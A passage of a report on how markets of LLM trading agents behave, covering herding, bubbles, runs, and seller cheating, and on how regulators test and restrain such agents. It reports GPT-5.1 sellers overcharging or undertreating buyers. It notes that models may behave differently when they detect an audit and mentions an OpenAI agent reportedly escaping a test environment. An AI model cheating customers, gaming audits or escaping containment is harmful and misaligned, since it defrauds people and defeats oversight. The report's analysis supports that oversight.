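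In one version, everyone knows that news has arrived. The price then reflects all the information in earlier trades, and a trader always does best by following their own signal. In the other version, news arrives only 15% of the time. The market maker can't tell whether it has, so it moves the price cautiously, and a trader with a signal can sometimes profit by copying earlier trades.

The table shows how often traders followed their signals, buying on white and selling on blue. The results by model come from Hansen and Lee (2026), an updated version of the work.

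| Traders | Everyone knows there is news | Market maker is unsure |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals | 46% | 51% |
| Average of four LLMs | 61% | 97% |
| Llama 3 70B | 98% | 100% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 71% | 100% |
| Nova Pro | 38% | 89% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 37% | 100% |

None of the LLMs herded in either version, and the professionals herded in only about 5% to 6% of their decisions, so herding explains little of the gap. People more often bet against the crowd or declined to trade.

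The professionals' score differed by five percentage points between the two versions, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's differed by 63 points. In the first version, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Nova Pro followed their signals less often than people did, mostly because they stayed out of the market after one of the two signals. A forecaster who had seen only the first version would have badly misjudged how these models behaved in the second.

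Following the signal was not always wise, either. In one session, earlier traders had bought four times and sold once, and the price stood at 62. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned that a blue signal left a 30% chance of 100, valued the asset at 30 and chose to sell. But the earlier trades were evidence too. If every buyer had seen white and every seller blue, each purchase multiplies the odds of 100 by 7/3 and each sale divides them by 7/3. With three more purchases than sales, and the agent's own blue signal, the odds are

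(7/3)³ × 3/7 ≈ 5.4 to 1

This is a probability of about 84%. Hansen and Lee get a value of 83 after allowing for a few traders who act at random. The agent was willing to accept 62 for something worth 83 on average.

When the researchers added guidance to the prompt on the most profitable strategy, agents went from never herding to herding in 47% of decisions. Their average payoff rose from 3.80 to 14.95, so a firm would have good reason to add similar guidance. Herding was also the best choice in 82% of cases, up from 37%, probably because copied trades made the trading history look more one-sided to the next agent.

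Agents also responded to changes that had no economic content. Those told to act as a human followed their signals 90% of the time, compared with 54% for those told to act as a robo-adviser. Agents followed 99% of their signals when green marked good news and red marked bad, but only 51% when the colours were swapped. In a quarter of decisions with swapped colours, they bought on bad news and sold on good. Swapped colours might confuse people too, but no human group was tested with them.

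Agents that never copy one another can still sell together, as they did after the false reports. In Hansen and Lee's experiment, each agent had its own signal, so those that followed their signals often traded in different directions.

### Five bubbles in six runs, and 26 in 50

In the forecasting market that Saxena and colleagues studied, five of the six human groups had formed bubbles, while a market of six different LLMs formed them in 26 of 50 runs. At first sight, the human outcome seems easier to predict because it was more consistent from one group to the next.

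Six groups are too few to establish this. The 95% confidence interval for the human markets' bubble rate, meaning the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the data, is about 36% to 99.6%. The lower end is 36% because, at that true rate, six groups would still produce five or more bubbles 2.5% of the time, which is the usual cut-off. Human markets might therefore form bubbles almost every time, or they might be about as hard to predict as the LLM market.

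If both kinds of market had the same true rate, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in five. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 83% and 52%, researchers would need roughly 35 runs of each kind. The runs that include people would require 210 participants.

In Bao and colleagues' study, which used larger human groups, six of the seven markets also had large bubbles. Counting all 13 human markets narrows the interval to between 55% and 98%. This hints that people are more consistent than the mixed LLM market, but the groups differed in size and the two teams defined bubbles differently.

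The comparison also depends on which LLM agents are used, and adding more human groups would not fix that. The 26 bubbles came from one combination of six models, and single-model markets nearly always repeated themselves. A researcher could therefore make LLM markets look more or less predictable than human ones by choosing different agents. Henning and colleagues' three mixed markets add little evidence, because one bubble in three markets is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 1% to 91%.

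### Investors who must guess what others will do

*Ex Machina*, by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues and published by the European Central Bank, gives a more explicit warning about predictability. It simulates investors in a fund who choose between withdrawing their money now and staying. Leaving pays 1. The payoff from staying depends on θ, the strength of the fund's investments, and on how many others leave, because the fund must sell assets at a loss to repay them.

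The fund has 50 investors, of whom 30 can leave, and must sell 1.25 worth of assets to repay each 1. If W investors leave, staying pays

2θ × (50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W)

Suppose θ is 0.55. Staying pays 1.10 if nobody leaves and 0.72 if the other 29 all leave. Staying is better than leaving if at most 13 others leave. Everyone staying is therefore an equilibrium, but so is everyone leaving, and theory does not predict which will happen. The same is true for any θ between 0.50 and 0.77. Leaving is always best below that range, and staying is always best above it.

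Q-learning programs learned to coordinate through repeated play. In every training run, after 500,000 rounds, they all left when θ was below about 0.56 and all stayed when it was higher. LLM investors, which were separate copies of DeepSeek-R1, did not agree with each other, even with identical prompts and a temperature of zero. Some expected the others to stay, some expected them to leave, and some chose the safe option.

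Anand and colleagues conclude from a comparison with Q-learning that LLM reasoning makes outcomes less predictable. They write that human investors share expectations and conventions that help them coordinate, but their study had no human participants and used economic theory as the benchmark for human behaviour.

Poor coordination can make the combined result of many decisions easier to forecast. If each of 30 investors independently has a 50% chance of leaving, the number who leave will be between 10 and 20 about 95% of the time. If they coordinate perfectly but nobody knows whether they will stay or leave, the number will be either 0 or 30. A fund manager deciding how much cash to keep would probably prefer the uncoordinated investors.

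The Q-learning programs were more predictable than the LLM investors, but they were also more likely to start a run on a healthy fund when Anand and colleagues gave the fund some chance of failing outright. The programs often left even when staying was the better choice whatever the others did. A failure pays nothing, so a few failures lowered a program's estimate of the payoff from staying, and it then rarely stayed long enough to correct the estimate. The LLM investors compared average payoffs and hardly changed their behaviour.

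Less precise information made the LLM investors more consistent. When each received a slightly different estimate of θ instead of the true value, they all reasoned that others would withdraw if their estimates fell below some cutoff. Withdrawals then followed the theory closely. How the fund publishes its results can therefore affect how predictable a group of LLM investors is, even if the model stays the same.

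### Rules that changed people's behaviour

Erlei and Meub (2026) provide the strongest evidence that experience with people can mislead us about LLM agents. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, they studied a market in which sellers know more than buyers, as mechanics and doctors often do. Four buyers and four sellers, all running on GPT-5.1, traded for 16 rounds. They then compared the agents with human participants in a 2011 experiment.

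Each buyer has either a small or a big problem, with equal probability, but only the seller can tell which. A cheap treatment costs the seller 2 and solves small problems. An expensive one costs 6 and solves either kind. Solving the problem is worth 10 to the buyer. A dishonest seller can give the cheap treatment for a big problem, or charge for the expensive treatment after giving the cheap one.

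In the basic market, people paid an average of 5.35, while agents paid between 3.43 and 4.66, depending on the sellers' instructions. Trade was also more concentrated among agents. Sellers with at least one customer had an average of 1.5 customers when the traders were people and between 3.0 and 3.9 when they were agents, because buyers' agents chose mainly on price and tended to choose the same seller. Few of them inferred a seller's incentive to cheat from its prices.

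Two rules could make cheating harder. Under the reputation rule, buyers can recognise sellers they have dealt with before. Under the visible-treatment rule, buyers can see which treatment they received, and the seller must charge the matching price. The table shows how often sellers gave, or intended to give, the cheap treatment for a big problem.

| Sellers | Neither rule | Reputation | Visible treatment | Both |
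|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 73% | 64% | 53% | 36% |
| GPT-5.1, no stated goal | 100% | 87% | 100% | 99% |
| GPT-5.1, maximise own payoff | 100% | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1, care only about fairness | 2% | 5% | 0% | 2% |
| GPT-5.1, maximise joint payoff | 6% | 3% | 3% | 13% |

Together, the two rules halved this kind of cheating among people but barely affected the agents. The agents' honesty depended almost entirely on one sentence in the prompt.

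In another sense, the agents were easier to forecast than people. Someone who had read the sellers' prompts could predict whether cheating would be rare or nearly universal, and without the prompts could still predict that it was likely to be one or the other. This polarisation comes partly from the design, which gave all four sellers in a market the same instructions, whereas four people would bring different attitudes to honesty.

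Erlei and Meub call the effect of such rules on agents "very context-dependent and difficult to predict". For example, reputation raised the market's total income from about $14.60 to $20.10 a round when agents had no stated goal, but lowered it from about $15 to $9.75 when agents were told to maximise their own payoff. In the human experiments, the rules either helped or made no difference.

This reversal deserves some caution. If sellers always give the cheap treatment and half the problems are small, a sale creates an average gain of $3, whatever the price, and four sales create $12. Agents told to maximise their own payoff cheated on practically every big problem, yet their markets averaged $15, which is more than this calculation predicts. Small problems may have been more common than intended in those runs, in which case some of the apparent effect of reputation was luck. This would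 not affect the figures on cheating, because they cover only big problems.

The study also used a single model and told every agent that the other participants were AIs. Agents might treat human customers differently.

### How quickly bubbles grow

Saxena and colleagues' data also allow a rough comparison of how much time people would have to react to a bubble. Bubbles in the human groups took an average of 15.6 periods to go from start to peak. For the four models that formed a bubble in every run, this took between 6.6 and 8.2 periods, about half as long.

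After the peak, the price fell by half in 3.2 periods in human markets, compared with 6.8 to 13.7 periods for three of the four LLMs. The fourth, o3, took 2.7 periods. An observer of an LLM market would therefore have had less warning as the price rose but, in most cases, more time as it fell.

The human averages are based on five bubbles. A period in this experiment is a step with no fixed length in minutes. In a live market, the number of steps would matter less than how often agents trade and how long staff take to intervene.

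### People and agents in the same market

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Manning and colleagues, 2025) compared 216 people with several LLMs in the same bargaining games. People bargaining with people achieved similar total gains to LLMs bargaining with LLMs. The LLMs made cautious, generous offers that other LLMs usually accepted, while people proposed trades that seemed fair to them and were refused more often. The similar totals don't show what would happen if a generous agent bargained with a person who insisted on a fair split.

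People may also behave differently when they know they are facing an LLM. In *Human Trust of AI Agents*, Schneier quotes the abstract of an experiment described as the first controlled laboratory study of this question to pay its participants. Participants played a guessing game won by whoever comes closest to a fixed fraction, such as two-thirds, of the average guess. If everyone is expected to guess 50, the best guess is about 33. If everyone reasons that way, the best guess is about 22, and repeating the reasoning leads to zero, the equilibrium.

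People chose significantly lower numbers against LLMs than against other people, mainly because more of them chose zero. They apparently expected the LLMs to reason all the way to the equilibrium. In a stock market, the same belief might lead people to trade closer to fundamental value. It could also cost them money, because some LLM agents in the forecasting experiments followed trends far above that value. The game has no asset or trading, so it can't show which effect would be larger.

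Erlei and Meub summarise two other experiments that involve people more indirectly. In the first, by Imas, Lee and Misra, people wrote the instructions for LLM agents that negotiated on their behalf. The writers' personalities influenced how the agents behaved, and outcomes varied more. This gives the claim some support, though it also suggests that human variety remains in a market when people delegate to agents. In the second, by Erlei, human customers trusted LLM sellers less than human ones when they could not see the LLM's goal.

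In older experiments that mixed people with conventional trading programs, prices tended to converge better than when either group traded alone. If that also holds for LLM agents, it would support the claim, because removing the people would make prices less orderly. But those programs followed fixed rules, and an LLM agent may change its strategy in response to the people it trades with.

The claim in its strict form remains untested, because none of these studies ran the same LLM agents in an asset market both with and without human traders and repeated each version often enough to compare the spread of outcomes.

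### The arguments on each side

The best argument that markets of LLM agents are less predictable than markets that include people is that nobody has a long record of how the agents behave. Economists have run bubble experiments with people since the 1980s, and human groups formed similar bubbles in studies published eleven years apart. Findings about an LLM may hold only until the supplier replaces it. In less than two years, newer models superseded all six that Henning and colleagues tested.

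Even a good record of agents' past behaviour covers only the prompts and rivals in it. Swapping two colours or adding a sentence about goals changed agents' behaviour more than many economic incentives did. Agents can also change strategy when their rivals change, as Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini did in the forecasting market. Human traders adapt too, but researchers have decades of evidence on how human traders tend to adapt.

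Agents are, however, much easier to study than people. Saxena and colleagues could start the same mixed market 50 times, whereas six human traders would remember the earlier runs. Researchers can save every prompt and reply, change one detail and see what happens. Hansen and Lee tried many variations that would have been too expensive with professionals. Markets that run on a single model are also often highly repeatable, even when the result is a bubble.

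Markets that include people are also hard to predict. Despite long experience with human investors, people were surprised by the 1987 crash and again in 2021, when small investors following social trends drove up the price of GameStop shares. A market of LLM agents could be hard to forecast and still be no less predictable than these markets.

Much of the disagreement depends on what the forecaster can see. Someone with every agent's model, prompt and notes could rerun the market to measure the odds of a bubble, which nobody can do as directly with people. An outsider with only past prices cannot do this, and may be relying on experience with people or with models that no longer trade. The claim is most plausible for that outsider, and every firm is partly in the same position because it can rerun only its own agent.

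## How markets of agents are tested and restrained

A firm can rerun only its own agent, but a central bank or an exchange could put many agents into a simulated market and rerun them together. Central banks have begun to build such simulations. Most restraints in live markets, such as trading pauses, are older than LLM agents, and each interrupts some feedback loops but not others.

### Testing a population

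The EU already requires tests of individual trading programs. Under rules in force since 2018, a firm that trades by algorithm must check that its program won't contribute to disorderly trading and that its systems can handle twice their recent peak in message traffic. An agent could pass these tests and still make a bubble worse because of the other agents in the market. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, made a bubble worse when it traded among five trend-followers.

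To test a population of agents, researchers have to vary which models are in it, and the number of combinations grows quickly. The 15 models in the forecasting study could fill its six places in 38,760 ways, and running each combination 50 times would take about 1.9 million simulations. A practical test would start with the mix of models that firms use and replace one at a time, since a supplier's update to a model would have much the same effect as replacing it.

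The number of reruns a tester needs depends on how rare a failure they want to rule out. If a market crashes with probability p in each run, the chance of seeing no crash in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The table shows how many runs without a crash it takes to bring that chance below 5%.

| Crash probability to rule out | Calm runs needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

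Even 2,995 calm runs test only the conditions simulated, so testers also need to add shocks. They can copy a running market, force the price down in one copy and compare the two, as Tran and Yu did with price cuts. If a forced fall of $1 grows to $1.25, the feedback strength κ from the earlier formula is 1 − 1/1.25, or 0.2. Testers need to try more than one size of shock, because selling may start only below a certain price, as in the example of five agents with loss limits.

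Repeating the test with rule-based traders helps to find the cause of a price crash. If the price still crashes when these traders have the same cash and information as the LLMs had, the market's trading rules are a more likely cause than the LLMs.

The last step is to measure how alike the agents are. Ross and colleagues call for such audits, which could use the method from their study of seven models. A single average could mislead, because Wang and Saxena's models looked diverse until they read a false report. Calm and stressful scenarios therefore need separate scores. The auditor should also weight agents by the orders they send, because a model that runs a third of the agents can place more than half of the orders.

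Correlation audits are still a proposal, and it isn't clear who would run them. A regulator could send firms a common set of scenarios and collect only the resulting orders, which would keep prompts private. But Breeden notes that some models behave differently in tests than in real use, and an agent that detected the audit might place unusually careful orders.

### Project Logos

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, announced a simulated market for LLM agents in June 2026. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes a collaboration with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank, in which LLM agents act as portfolio managers and decide how to divide money between assets. A poster for BIS's *Project Logos* gives five aims:

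- observe LLM agents in market-like conditions
- compare them with rule-based agents
- find out what makes their behaviour correlated
- examine whether they amplify stress
- explore interventions that change how they behave

The partners plan to produce a working prototype and a report. BIS listed the project as ongoing in June and had posted no results by August. In late November, Business Quarter still described it as under way.

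The fourth aim is probably the most urgent for the Bank of England. Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) reported in April that the Bank's tests would focus on herding that could deepen sell-offs. The third and fifth aims would help in choosing a remedy, because a restraint that works on one cause of selling may have little effect on another.

Logos compares LLM managers only with rule-based ones, so its results may not show whether all-agent markets are less predictable than markets that include people. It also covers only portfolio managers, who adjust their holdings fairly slowly, whereas the traders who withdrew or traded contracts back and forth in the 2010 flash crash were mostly market makers and high-frequency firms.

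### Rivals that the simulation leaves out

The main objection to all such tests is that live traders will invent strategies that the simulation didn't contain. A remedy that worked in the simulation may even prompt new strategies by making agents' trades easier to anticipate.

Suppose an agent has to sell 50,000 shares and spreads the sale over five days. The price starts at $100 and moves by $1 for every 10,000 shares. In a simulation with no other traders, the price falls to $95 and the agent receives an average of $97.50.

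A second simulation could add a rival that has worked out the agent's pattern. The rival sells 20,000 borrowed shares just before the agent starts, which lowers the price to $98. The agent's sales then lower it to $93, and the rival raises it to $95 by buying its shares back. The rival makes $100,000, and the agent receives $100,000 less than it did without the rival. The final price is the same in both cases, but with the rival the lowest price is $2 lower, which the first simulation would not have shown.

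Testers can reduce this problem by adding agents that try only to profit from the others. Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (FPC), suggested in a 2024 speech that firms test trading programs in multi-agent simulations before using them. These tests would uncover some hostile strategies, but finding none is weak evidence that none exist, because rivals in live markets have more time and more money at stake.

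The objection applies much less to failed tests. If a population of agents crashes when nobody is trying to exploit it, the designers have found a real weakness, though it may be larger or smaller in a live market. Simulated markets are therefore better for ruling out dangerous designs than for certifying that a design is safe.

### What is in force

The table lists the main restraints, the problem each one addresses and its legal status.

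| Restraint | Problem it addresses | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Trading pauses | Fast selling | In force in the US, the EU and elsewhere |
| A kill switch at each firm | One firm's faulty program | In force in the EU |
| A market-wide kill switch for AI | Faulty models trading together | An idea for study |
| Frequent batch auctions | The race to be first | Used by some trading venues, not a general requirement |
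| Limits on agents' messages or on what they see of rivals' prices | Coordinated prices | Proposals, though price-fixing agreements are already illegal |
| Variety of models and data | Shared errors | Proposal |
| Limits on orders | Large errors by one firm | In force in the US and the EU |
| Human approval for risky actions | Errors by individual agents | Non-binding international guidance |

The rules in force cover LLM agents because they cover any trading program, but their authors did not have LLMs in mind.

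### Pauses and kill switches

A trading pause gives buyers time to arrive. In the US, all share trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. Neither of these pauses applies late in the day. A 20% fall stops trading until the next day. Individual shares have their own price bands and shorter pauses.

The evidence on trading pauses is mixed. In 2010, the E-mini steadied after a five-second pause. But on March 16, 2020, the S&P 500 triggered the 7% pause soon after trading opened and still ended the day down 12%. In January 2016, China introduced a pause at 5% and an early close at 7%. The market hit both thresholds on two of the first four trading days, and China then suspended the system. One explanation is that traders rushed to sell before a halt could prevent them from selling.

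In the five-agent example, a pause in trading after the second sale would change nothing by itself. The third agent's limit would still be $96, so it would sell as soon as trading resumed unless a buyer had appeared. An LLM agent might also see the halt mentioned in its next prompt and treat it as bad news. Researchers could test this fairly easily by running two copies of a simulated market and halting trading in only one.

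A comparison of two episodes in a live market gives better evidence that the speed of selling matters than the simulations of slower trading do. In autumn 2022, UK insurers and pension funds sold government bonds so quickly that the market stopped working properly and the central bank stepped in. The Bank of England's July 2026 *Financial Stability Report* compares this with spring 2026, when hedge funds sold roughly twice as much by value, but over a month instead of a week, and the market kept working. Speed isn't the whole explanation. The 2022 sales were 80% as large as those in 2026 when measured by exposure to interest rates, and some hedge funds were buying in 2026.

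Kill switches act on the trader instead of the market. EU rules require firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their waiting orders at once. The US firm Knight Capital's losses in August 2012 show why this is useful. Its faulty software sent millions of unintended orders in 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. US rules already required brokers to have automatic risk controls, but regulators later found that Knight's were inadequate.

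A kill switch stops new trades but does not undo old ones, so the firm may be left with a large position to sell. If many firms use their switches at once, they also remove needed buyers from a falling market, as automatic stops did in 2010.

Breeden has suggested exploring a switch that would limit or stop trading across the whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. To stop only the AI agents, an exchange would have to know which orders were theirs. EU firms must record which algorithm made each trading decision, but they don't have to record which LLM it uses. The switch would also have to be outside the agent, for example in the software that passes orders to the exchange. Reuters' *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026) reports growing concern among policymakers that AI systems can get around safeguards, after an OpenAI agent escaped a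 test environment in July.

### Batch auctions

In a continuous market, the first trader to react to news can buy at the old price before others update it. The economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed in 2015 that exchanges collect orders for a short interval and then match them at a single price. Traders whose orders arrive in the same interval would compete on price rather than speed.

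Their proposal was aimed at firms that compete over tiny fractions of a second. LLM agents would need much longer intervals between auctions. Suppose one agent takes three seconds to respond to news and another takes five. With an auction every second, the faster agent always gets into an earlier one. With an auction every ten seconds, this happens 20% of the time, and with one every minute, about 3%. But a minute is a long wait for traders who need to sell or offset a risk.

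Batching may also help LLM agents that are bad at haggling, as Chupilkin's call market did for three of the four models. In the Microsoft marketplace, holding every proposal until a deadline would remove the reward for replying first. The marketplace would also have to shuffle the proposals, because a model that favours the first reply might instead favour the first proposal listed.

Other loops can still form when orders are batched. For example, the sellers that agreed on minimum prices by message did so in a market that matched everyone's orders together each round. Batching doesn't correct shared errors either. If 400 agents believe the same false report, their sell orders all arrive in the same auction.

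Stock exchanges have long used batch auctions to open and close the trading day. Taiwan's exchange used them throughout the day until 2020, when it switched to continuous trading.

### Messages and price disclosure

Blocking messages between competing agents would stop them from making explicit deals, but GPT-4 sellers kept prices high without any messages. Agents could also communicate through their bids. In US auctions of radio licences in 1996 and 1997, some human bidders used the last three digits of a bid to name another licence and warn a rival away from it. The regulator later made bidders choose from a list of permitted amounts. An exchange could restrict agents' bids in a similar way, but the agents could still signal by raising or lowering prices.

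A ban on messages would also remove the written record of explicit deals, so recording the messages may be more useful to investigators.

EU exchanges also limit how many orders a trader may send for each completed trade. The limit protects the exchange's systems from overload but has little effect on collusion, since two sellers can coordinate even if each sets only one price a day.

Changing what agents see looks more promising. In an experiment by Bichler and colleagues, hiding rivals' prices and summarising the history lowered prices. But Banchio and Skrzypacz's programs bid more competitively when they learned the lowest bid that would have won, so it may be most useful to show agents what they needed to bid but hide who undercut whom.

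Shops can't hide their prices from rivals without hiding them from customers, and financial rules generally require exchanges to publish trades so that investors can judge whether they got a fair price. Disclosure is therefore easiest to limit in private auctions, where the organiser already decides what bidders learn.

### Variety and limits on authority

Using more models reduces shared errors, but adding model families beyond the second soon stops helping. Different data sources may also all repeat the same false report. In Kohli's simulation, extra suppliers reduced market-wide falls only when one supplier's model failed.

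Individual firms also have little incentive to add variety, because a firm that switches to a less popular model bears the loss if that model is worse, while most of the benefit goes to the rest of the market. The UK has a regime for supervising technology suppliers that are critical to finance, but the Bank of England said in July that it still needed to be put into operation. The regime is meant to keep services running, so a supplier could comply fully even if every agent using its model made the same bad trade.

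Limits on what an agent may do are easier to enforce because ordinary software can check every order. US and EU rules already require automatic checks on order size and other risks before an order reaches the exchange. These checks limit each firm's mistakes but not the combined trading of all firms, so a thousand agents that may each sell 1,000 shares can still sell a million in total. Kohli's cap on agents' combined trading addresses this, but someone would have to add up the orders across firms.

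Human approval has a similar weakness. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, wants firms to set risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask a person for approval. If the trigger is a large fall in prices, many agents will ask at once. Five employees who need two minutes per decision would take 80 minutes to clear 200 requests. The delay might help the market by spreading out sales, but it would also hold up purchases.

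### What regulators want

Regulators mostly agree about the danger. Jakubowski (2026), in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, reports that Hall warned in November that agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the standing offers that keep a market liquid. According to Business Quarter, the FPC thinks trouble could arise even if every agent works as intended. The Bank of England's November report also associates AI with closer ties between firms through shared technology and suppliers.

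Regulators have been slower to propose rules for whole populations of agents. The FSB's guidance, finalised in October, lists 12 practices for firms that adopt AI. A&O Shearman's *FSB consults on sound practices for responsible adoption of AI* (2026) summarises the June draft, in which four practices concerned governance and six concerned managing risk from development to use. The practices could prevent many individual failures, but a firm could follow them all without learning how its agent behaves among other firms' agents.

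The practices aren't binding. The FSB's draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), states that the board's decisions create no legal obligations, and the law firm Orrick (2026) notes that the practices were not meant to become an international standard. GFMA (2026), the trade association for large financial firms, argued in July that regulators should not turn the practices into prescriptive rules, and welcomed the draft's point that avoiding AI can also create risks.

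Reuters reports that, in the final version, the FSB dropped its advice to treat AI as "synthetic employees" and instead warned that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret goals in unexpected ways. This change fits the laboratory evidence, in which rules that halved one kind of cheating among human sellers had almost no effect on GPT-5.1.

Breeden goes further than the FSB practices. She argues that it now matters both whether firms can use models well and whether the financial system can observe and contain their combined behaviour. Besides a market-wide switch, she suggests studying whether agents' goals could include public policy objectives, such as keeping markets stable. Earlier, in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026) had rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that the Bank was taking a "wait and see" approach. The Bank is studying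 the problem, but its ideas for restraining agents as a group are not yet rules.

Scientific advisers to the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors risks to the EU's whole financial system, published a report on AI in December 2025. Their suggestions included stronger circuit breakers and changes to capital and liquidity requirements. These too are proposals, and the board can issue warnings and recommendations but not binding rules.

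The FPC still considers the use of agents in systemically important functions to be limited, and wants safeguards to develop as agents gain authority. That is reasonable if adoption is gradual, but the Bank warns in its July report that firms may begin to rely on agents more directly for trading once the agents outperform older models in tests. A test that measures only profit would not show whether an agent makes the market less stable.
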